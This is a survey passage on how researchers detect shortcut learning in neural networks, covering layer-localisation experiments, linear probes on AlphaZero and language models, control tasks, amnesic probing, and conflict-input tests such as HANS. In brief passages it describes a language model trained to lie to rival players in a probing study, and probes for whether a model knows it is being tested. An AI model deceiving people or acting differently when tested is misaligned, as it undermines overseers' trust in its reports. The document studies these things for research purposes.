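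How much of the image a network's cues cover is a better guide to whether it uses relations than whether those cues are textures or shapes. The curve of an ear is a shape, but a network can recognise it without relating it to distant parts of the image. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with sets of 16 square pieces made by an image generator. The pieces in a set form one picture, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a second. A network gets a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. Guessing among the nine categories would earn a point about 1% of the time.

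BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Two transformers with the same design and similar ImageNet accuracy scored 23.6% when trained on category labels and 77.8% when trained to match images with text. Training on repainted images greatly increased the 2018 shape score but had little effect on this score, so a network can rely less on texture without getting much better at using the arrangement of parts.

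### Training some layers on clean data

The Dominoes experiment shows which feature a network relies on but not which of its layers are responsible. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated this by training different parts of one network on different data. They used three tasks:

- CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a handwritten digit blended into the corner as the cue
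- Waterbirds, with the background as the cue
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities, where the task is to tell whether the hair is blond and the cue is gender

In the clean version of each dataset, the cue is unrelated to the answer. To make the skewed version, Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced most of the images, up to 127 in every 128, with ones in which the cue matches the answer. They tested three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and a transformer (DeiT-Ti), and divided each into six blocks of layers. In the main experiments, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

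Let er be the error rate on clean test images, and let B be the blocks under study. The two metrics are:

- encoding(B) = er(all blocks skewed) − er(B clean, the rest skewed)
- forgetting(B) = er(B skewed, the rest clean) − er(all blocks clean)

Encoding is the error removed by training block B on clean data while the rest of the network still trains on skewed data. High encoding means that B was making the cue easy for the other blocks to use. Forgetting is the error added by training B on skewed data while the rest trains on clean data. High forgetting means that B no longer passes on features that would generalise, and the other blocks can't make up for the loss. Tsoy and Konstantinov divide both by the full gap, er(all blocks skewed) − er(all blocks clean). They train the blocks together so that each can adapt gradually to the others.

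For example, ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.3% after training on clean CIFAR-10 data and 25.3% after training on skewed data, in which a strongly visible digit accompanied nearly every image. The gap was 21 percentage points. The fifth block's share of encoding was 66%, so training that block alone on clean data would lower the error from 25.3% to about 11%. Its share of forgetting was only 5%, so training it alone on skewed data would raise the error from 4.3% to about 5.4%.

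No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of the networks. For ResNet-18 on this task, the six encoding shares add up to 144%, and the six forgetting shares to only 11%. One would expect these totals if the cue passes through several blocks in turn, so that training any one of them on clean data disrupts it, while the other blocks can largely compensate for a single badly trained one. In VGG-11 on CelebA, training only the fifth block on clean data even raised the error, from 21.3% to 32.5%.

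Because the blocks interact, Tsoy and Konstantinov also enlarged B one block at a time, starting from the input, and recorded how much each block added. These are the results for ResNet-18, as percentages of the full gap:

| Task and metric | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, encoding | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds, encoding | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
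| CelebA, encoding | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, forgetting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Waterbirds, forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| CelebA, forgetting | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deeper layers mostly forget the features that would generalise. This order is consistent, but which layers do the encoding varies with the network and dataset. In the transformer, 80% of the encoding of the digit took place in blocks 2 and 3, whereas in the convolutional networks most of it took place in blocks 3 and 4. On CelebA, block 5 contributed about 60% of the encoding in all four networks. The dataset and the network's design together explain more than 80% of the variation in where encoding takes place.

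"Forgetting" is also a slightly misleading name, because most of it occurs in block 6, a single linear layer that turns features into scores. Training the first five blocks of ResNet-18 on skewed CIFAR-10 images and only the last layer on clean ones removed about three quarters of the extra error. Most of the useful features must therefore have survived in the earlier blocks, which is why some researchers try to repair shortcuts by retraining only the last layer.

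### When depth is evidence of a cue

Even if the answer can be read from an early layer, the network may not be relying on a cue. In the Dominoes images, the digits were equally easy to read whether they were the cue or the task. A relation can also appear early if its parts are close together, such as a queen and an attacker on the next square. In a transformer like Leela, even the first layer can link squares at opposite ends of the board.

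Early readability is more suspicious when the real task is known to be hard. Murali and colleagues trained a 121-layer network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, which is difficult even for radiologists. After one pass through the training data, many images already had prediction depths of only 4 or 40. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to irrelevant marks and to chest drains, tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network ranked a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random healthy one 94% of the time if the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain, but only 74% if not. The low prediction depths were a useful warning, but identifying the cue required the heat maps and the comparison of patients.

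A limited field of view can provide stronger evidence of a shortcut. A rook on a1 and a queen on a8 are seven squares apart. After four 3×3 convolutions, a square halfway between them can receive information about both, but after three, no activation depends on both pieces. If the rest of the board stays the same, a linear probe on those activations, which only adds them up with weights, gives a score for the rook's square plus a score for the queen's square. No such sum can determine in every case whether two pieces share a file. If the probe is still accurate on ordinary positions, it must be using cues such as where each piece tends to stand.

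This argument fails if the network has attention or pools information from the whole board, since either can connect distant squares in one step. It also fails for relations that a sum of separate scores can capture, such as "greater than". A more powerful probe that reads all the squares at once, such as the nearest-neighbour vote behind prediction depth, might combine the two locations itself even though the network has not. This matters for experiments like those on AlphaZero, which probe every layer in turn.

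An answer readable only in late layers may still come from a cue rather than a relation. The vehicles in the Dominoes images were a cue with a high prediction depth, and the gender cue in CelebA formed mainly in the second-to-last block. A cue may also depend on the whole input, like the number of distinct symbols in a string, so the network can't compute it until it has combined information from distant parts of the input.

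A convolutional network that computes the relation should make attacks from nearby squares readable in earlier layers than attacks from further away. A cue based only on the queen's square should not produce this pattern, so finding it would be stronger evidence that the network computes the relation.

Transformers need a different test, one that intervenes on the network, because distance doesn't limit what their early layers can compute. Doshi and colleagues took a transformer that scored 61% on the rearranged pictures and restricted attention in one part of the network at a time. When each patch could draw only on patches at most two steps away, the score fell sharply if the restriction was in the middle layers, but much less if it was near the start or the end. Allowing only patches further away than that hardly changed the score. The network's middle layers therefore depend on links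 between distant parts of the image.

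## What it shows that a property can be read from the activations

A **linear probe** multiplies each of a network's activations by a weight and adds up the results. To build one for queen captures, researchers run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations at one layer, and have a chess program label each position "yes" or "no" for whether the side to move can take the queen. They adjust the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the total is high for "yes" positions and low for "no" positions. Then they test the probe on new positions. Other researchers have used probes to look for the board in Othello networks and for future moves in Leela.

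McGrath and colleagues trained probes for more than a hundred chess concepts. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe's output is

p = σ(w·z + b)

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at one layer of AlphaZero, w holds the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, which makes the probe "sparse" and less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data.

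The positions came from 100,000 human games. Each yes-or-no concept was present in half the positions, so guessing would be right half the time. The score is 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the 20 layers and at many points during the network's million training steps. The positions and the procedure stayed the same, so differences between a concept's scores had to come from the activations.

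### Easy to read or merely present

No layer can add information about the position. If X is the position and Z<sub>1</sub> and Z<sub>2</sub> are the activations at two successive layers, then I(X; Z<sub>2</sub>) ≤ I(X; Z<sub>1</sub>), where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This data processing inequality holds because the second layer receives only the output of the first. The input therefore already determines whether the queen is open to capture, and a powerful enough probe could compute the answer directly from the input.

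The layers change the form of the information. McGrath and colleagues compare this to encrypting an image, which preserves its content but makes it much harder to understand. A probe has limited capacity, so its score measures how easily it can extract a property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three questions: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a probe has to be to extract it.

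The main reason to keep probes simple is that a simple probe can do little computation of its own. If a linear probe's score rises from one layer to the next, the network has probably done some of the computation that the probe can't. A fall is harder to interpret. In the trained AlphaZero, the score for Stockfish's overall measure of threats peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. The later layers may have discarded the information after using it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

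### Mate threats and queen captures

One of the concepts was whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. The probes predicted it accurately, and their accuracy rose throughout the network's layers. AlphaZero's network is trained only to predict the result of the game and the moves chosen by a search program, which uses the network to try out lines of play. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. But an exposed king with an enemy queen nearby also suggests a mate threat, and the probes' accuracy alone doesn't rule out that the network relies on such patterns.

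The score for capturing the queen was also high, and it rose over the early layers. A network that traces lines of attack should produce this rise, because its convolutions are small and nearby captures would become readable in earlier layers than distant ones. However, the score combines captures from all distances, so it doesn't show that the later gains came from distant attackers. The rise could also come from a cue such as the number of enemy pieces around the queen, which could become more accurate as the layers cover more of the board.

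McGrath and colleagues found some further evidence in the largest errors of a different probe, which used layer 10 to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. In 12 of these cases the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately. The probe wasn't trained to detect queen captures, so the activations it relied on must vary with them or with something that accompanies them.

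McGrath and colleagues used two controls. They trained probes on the raw input, to see what the network's layers add, and they trained probes to predict a random number for each position. The second control is weak because no probe can predict random numbers for new positions. A high score would reveal a fault in the procedure, but a low score doesn't rule out that the probes for real properties rely on cues.

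The raw-input control ought to be stronger, because a linear probe can use the queen's square directly from the input. If the probe has no sparsity penalty, any gain in deeper layers should come from something more than a sum of separate scores for each square. Sparse probes could read the number of White's pieces and the number of Black's pieces from the input, but could read the difference only after the network had been training for some time. An unrestricted linear probe could have computed that difference from the input, since it is a plain sum. A sparse probe can therefore improve with depth merely because the network has gathered a widely spread cue into a few activations.

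### The confounder and the pinned queen

A sparse probe can also make a relation look like a cue. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with one activation per square that is positive if the queen stands there and the opponent can take her, and zero otherwise. The ideal probe would give all 64 activations the same weight. But training penalizes weights, and queens are captured more often on some squares than on others, so the sparse probe may keep only the weights for the common squares. It would then make errors even though the network had computed the relation exactly. If the network represented only the queen's location, a probe might well put its weights on the same squares.

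The usual way to separate a concept from its confounders is to change one and hold the rest fixed. McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult in chess with the example of a pinned queen, which shields its king from, say, an enemy rook. To test whether the network responds to the possible capture, we would want the same position with the queen safe. Moving the queen off the line saves it but puts the king in check. Removing the rook or blocking it with a pawn changes the material or ends the pin. After any of these changes, the output could differ because of something other than the queen's safety.

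McGrath and colleagues suggest instead altering the activations from which the probe reads the capture. This would test whether the network uses whatever is encoded there, but it could push the network into a state that no real position produces and make the results incoherent.

### Untrained networks and random labels

A network's design can make a property easy to read before any training. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that assembles drug molecules step by step. Linear probes could read eleven chemical properties from its activations, but they did about as well on a network of the same design with random weights. For drug-likeness, the two scores were within 0.005. The high scores therefore don't show what the network had learned. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, followed AlphaZero from its random starting weights and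 found that probe accuracy on many concepts began to climb only after about 32,000 training steps. This shows that training made the concepts easier to read, but training can make confounders easier to read too.

A high score may also reflect what the probe has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this, using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this **control task** only by memorising each word's tag. **Selectivity** is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

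| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise almost any tagging, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to ten units hardly affected its part-of-speech accuracy.

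Selectivity can also separate networks with nearly equal scores. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained version of ELMo and 96.6% on the trained model's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task is due entirely to the probe, because the activations may contain information that helps to predict even random labels. The control shows that the probe isn't just memorising, but a confounder that the network represents clearly would also give high selectivity. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the network "genuinely encodes" the property.

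A control can be more informative when it targets one suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by reading only their position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

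The same method would work for chess. If we shuffled the labels among positions with the queen on the same square, a probe that reads only the queen's location would score the same as before. If a probe scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it would have to be using something else, though that could still be another cue.

### Labels that always agree

If a confounder matches the property on every training example, those examples can't show which of the two the probe reads, however many there are. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. The truth and the required answer are the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a "truth probe" trained only on ally trials is equally a "required answer"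 probe.

Jayabahu tested a model trained to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked almost all of them backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, but extra ally trials could not have helped the first probe distinguish what is true from what the model says, because the two always agree on those trials.

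Testing on new examples from the same source doesn't help either. In another model, two probes were both perfect on new ally trials, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials. So a probe, like the network it is meant to explain, can be perfect on new examples from one source and still fail on examples from another.

The confounder is often something mundane, such as the format of the examples. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined probes that seemed to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in a language model. The three sets of examples came from different datasets, and differences in format were enough to separate them perfectly. The paper recommends checking whether a probe predicts an example's source as accurately as it predicts the property. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same doubt about probes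 meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

### Removing what the probe reads

Even a probe that reads the right property doesn't show that the network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final layer and removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing the activations h with h − (w·h)w, which makes the probe's sum always zero. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

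| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
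| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did great harm, but with 45 types to remove, this meant deleting 585 of BERT's 768 directions, which alone caused much of the damage. Across the properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage. In these tests, BERT could see the words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than the random control did. Removing information at the final layer also can't show whether earlier layers had already used it.

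A drop in performance isn't conclusive, because deleting one property can also delete others that are correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by giving BERT the correct part of speech after the deletion and retraining its last step. For the 12 part-of-speech types, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, which suggests that the deletion had destroyed little else of importance.

An unchanged output isn't conclusive either, because the method removes only what a linear probe can read. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) removed the average atomic mass of materials from several networks' activations in a similar way. A linear probe then explained none of its variation, but a nonlinear one still explained 68% to 95%. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention both on how completely it changes the target property and on how well it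 preserves others. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an intervention that changes nothing scores badly even though it preserves the other properties.

Even if a probe's direction affects the output, the features most closely aligned with it may not be responsible for that effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, once by alignment with a truth probe and once by influence on the model's true-or-false answers. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing sets of features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment and 1% for random sets. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between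 the first two figures narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

A probe's accuracy at a given layer also may not show how much that layer affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count objects and copied activations between images with different counts. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, yet copying a single patch could change the answer from one to two. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of a model because the tasks used different words, but the sixth layer mattered most for behaviour.

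A failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), success depends on the arrangement of the activations, the share of inputs that carry the signal and the number of examples, so a failed probe may have had too little data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a small nonlinear probe to repeat readings on which a linear probe had done poorly, and the nonlinear probe recovered nothing more. This makes it more likely that the properties were absent, but doesn't prove it.

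### Encoding and use in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested separately whether a network encodes a concept and whether the program built on it uses that concept to win. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. One of their nine concepts was the bridge, which is two of a player's pieces separated by two empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and connect the pieces.

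For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which preserved the information but made the boards meaningless as Hex. The network's architecture doesn't encode which cells are neighbours, so before training the rearrangement should make no difference on average. A gap between the real and rearranged boards therefore reflects what the network has learned. The trained network showed such gaps, especially for patterns connected to the edges of the board.

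The probes may still have detected less than the full concept. Lovering and colleagues made boards without the pattern by scattering its pieces at random. Such boards would seldom contain two pieces at the right distance with an enemy piece in one of the cells between them. A probe could therefore do well by detecting two pieces at that distance, regardless of whether the cells between them were empty.

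To test whether the program could use each concept, they built 100 positions per concept in which it would win if it made the moves the concept requires and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all seven concepts that help a player to connect. Its play began to improve before the probes did. The full program searches through possible moves, so it can find the second cell of a bridge by trying it out, and the network later learns to imitate the search's choices. The full program's success is therefore weaker evidence about the network than the network's own success without search, which came later.

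The other two concepts concern cells that a player should leave empty because filling them achieves nothing. The program still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of tests. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move doesn't reduce its reward if it is sure to win anyway. The wasted moves therefore don't necessarily mean that it failed to detect these cells.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the representations found by the probes cause the winning moves. They also point out that every winning move in their tests interrupts a chain that the opponent is about to complete. A program that only blocked such chains would pass without recognising a bridge. To rule this out, the tests would need positions where blocking the chain and completing the bridge require different moves.

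## Inputs on which the cue and the relation disagree

When the task is to compare two pairs of symbols, a well-chosen input can expose a cue without anyone looking inside the network. In the string 3,3,3,7, the first two symbols match and the last two differ, so the right answer is no. But the string has two distinct symbols, so the counting rule gives yes. The string is a **conflict input**, an input for which the cue and the relation give different answers.

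No such string occurred in training, because the two pairs in a training string never shared a symbol. If we draw four digits at random, the two rules disagree on 32.5% of strings. How often a cue fails therefore depends on where the inputs come from. A tester who suspects a particular cue can choose inputs on which it always fails.

### How much an ordinary test can hide

Suppose that the two rules disagree on 5% of the inputs in an ordinary test. On those inputs, a network's answer follows the cue a fraction *q* of the time and the relation the rest of the time. If the network makes no other mistakes, then

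- accuracy on the ordinary test = 1 − 0.05*q*
- accuracy on conflict inputs = 1 − *q*

A network with *q* = 0.4 scores 98% on the ordinary test and 60% on conflict inputs. A network that always follows the cue still scores 95% on the ordinary test but gets every conflict input wrong.

An ordinary test of 1,000 inputs contains only about 50 conflict inputs. If we estimated *q* from those and got 0.4, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. With 1,000 conflict inputs made for the purpose, it would be 3 points.

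When there are only two possible answers, a network can score low for reasons other than following the cue. A network that guesses on unfamiliar strings scores about 50%, the same as one that follows the cue half the time. A network that always answers yes gets 3,3,3,7 wrong, just as the counting rule does. It helps to include strings on which the counting rule wrongly gives no. In 3,7,3,8 both pairs differ, so the right answer is yes, but the rule gives no because there are three distinct symbols. A network that fails consistently on both kinds of string is neither guessing nor always giving the same answer.

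### Judging entailment from one sentence

In natural language inference, a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, two research groups found that classifiers given only the hypothesis do well above chance on the standard datasets, even though the correct answer depends on how the two sentences relate.

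Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the test on MNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 training pairs for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Their classifier only adds up weights for the words and two-word phrases in the hypothesis, but it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The strongest such cues in MNLI are negation words such as "not" and "never", which are especially common in contradictions. On ANLI, a later dataset whose writers were asked to fool strong models, the classifier scored 42% to 43%.

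These scores show that the datasets contain cues. They don't show that a network uses those cues when it has both sentences.

### The HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for cues that involve both the premise and the hypothesis. They suspected that networks treat a hypothesis as entailed if it repeats words from the premise, and they tested three versions of this heuristic, each a special case of the previous one.

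| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that ... | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of it | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

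The training data gave networks little reason to avoid these heuristics. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. The exceptions make up less than 0.07% of the training data. If the test data are similar, a network that always followed the heuristic where it applies would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a network could handle them with a second cue.

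To build their test, called HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense together, so that a network could not reject a hypothesis merely because it was absurd. Where an example depended on how a verb can be used, they chose verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction.

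"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four networks trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN receives each sentence's parse tree, and BERT was pretrained on a large body of text. HANS has only two answers, entailed and not entailed, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Network | MNLI test | Overlap, heuristic right | Subsequence, heuristic right | Constituent, heuristic right | Overlap, heuristic wrong | Subsequence, heuristic wrong | Constituent, heuristic wrong |
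|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

By the formula above, BERT's *q* was between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the heuristic. Its accuracy varied greatly between templates. On pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", it correctly rejected the hypothesis 39% of the time. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it was wrong every time.

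HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailed (75%) or not entailed (77%), so their mistakes did not follow the heuristics.

DA cannot solve many of these examples because it has no information about word order. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the necessary information but failed because MNLI did not make clear how to apply it to entailment. Earlier work had found that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires it to tell subjects from objects.

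McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT after adding 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the training data, and the results support their conclusion. BERT's score rose to 100% on all six parts of the test, while its MNLI score hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

They then left some templates out of the added data to test whether BERT would generalize to them. It still scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects when that template was left out. But in another run they left out passive premises that entail their hypotheses and kept passive premises that don't. BERT's accuracy on the omitted kind fell from 100% to 0%. Training on the conflict inputs had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, which was to answer "not entailed" whenever the premise was passive.

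### Copies that differ only in their random seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI from the same pretrained weights. The training runs differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices made in training. Here the seed determined the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

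The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, but between 0% and 66.2% on one kind of conflict input, the HANS examples with subject and object swapped.

This can happen because conflict inputs are so rare in MNLI that training barely favors a copy that handles them over one that doesn't, so small random differences can decide which rule a copy learns. A HANS score for a single trained network is therefore weak evidence about its design or its training data. The BERT that scored 0% on swapped sentences in 2019 might have done much better with another seed. To compare two designs, researchers need to train several copies of each.

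### Minimally edited pairs

An even closer comparison uses two inputs that differ as little as possible but have opposite right answers. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both premises contain the same words, so a rule that depends only on which words occur must give the same answer for both and will be right on exactly one.

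In chess, suppose White has a rook on a1 and Black has a queen on a8, with nothing between them. A tester could move a white pawn from b4 to a4, where it blocks the rook. The queen's square and the number of pieces stay the same, but the rook can no longer take the queen. If a network's output doesn't change, it isn't checking whether the path is clear.

Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) made this approach a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They had experts edit test examples from ten language datasets in small ways that usually changed the right answer. An original example and its edited versions form a **contrast set**. Networks did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25% on some datasets.

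Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a network gets every example right. Consistency can reveal reliance on a cue that average accuracy hides. On passive premises in HANS, BERT scored 100% when the hypothesis was entailed and 0% when it was not. Its average of 50% is the same as for guessing, but if each entailed example were paired with a non-entailed one, its consistency would be 0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

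### Generating tests automatically

Editing examples by hand is slow, and the simplest alternative is a template like those in HANS. The template determines the right answer, so a program can produce thousands of examples without anyone labelling them. But all the examples from a template have the same structure, which a network can learn to recognise.

In board games, the rules determine whether a capture is possible, so a program can label any position it generates. Choosing informative inputs is harder. Researchers studying look-ahead in chess use a weaker network to choose altered positions, and researchers studying questions that chain several facts remove those with known shortcuts.

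A language model can also rewrite existing problems. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to change the rules of 500 mathematics problems. One new rule puts addition before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. A model that applies the usual rule out of habit gets the rewritten problem wrong. Chen and colleagues removed 28 rewritten problems that had no solution.

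The study tested three small language models, each trained in two ways. Outcome training rewards only a correct final answer, while process training rewards each correct step.

| Model | Outcome training: original problems | Outcome training: changed rules | Process training: original problems | Process training: changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
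| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The changed problems may be somewhat harder, but that cannot easily explain the whole drop. With process training, the same models did about as well on the original problems and lost much less when the rules changed. The written reasoning also suggests habit, since outcome-trained models often restated the new rule and then calculated with the usual one. However, all three models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to larger or newer ones.

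### Language models of 2025 and 2026

HANS is no longer a good test for new language models. It has been public since 2019, and a network can gain a lot from seeing its templates, as BERT did when it reached a perfect score after retraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore created new entailment examples in autumn 2026 and tested eight language models on them. Most were recent, such as Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, but they also included GPT-4o from 2024.

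The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, so it had similar cues. The other avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the examples without knowing the intended answers, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the examples whose labels matched those answers. This left 168 examples in the MNLI style and 148 in the other.

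They also removed words that people need to judge the relation, then measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy after removal − chance) / (accuracy before removal − chance)

Chance accuracy is one third here, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its advantage over chance. For most of the models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first corrected for any general preference for one answer. They did not test Grok 4.7 in the last condition. The table gives the range across models.

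| Input | Measure | MNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | Accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Nouns removed | Advantage kept | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs left | Advantage kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

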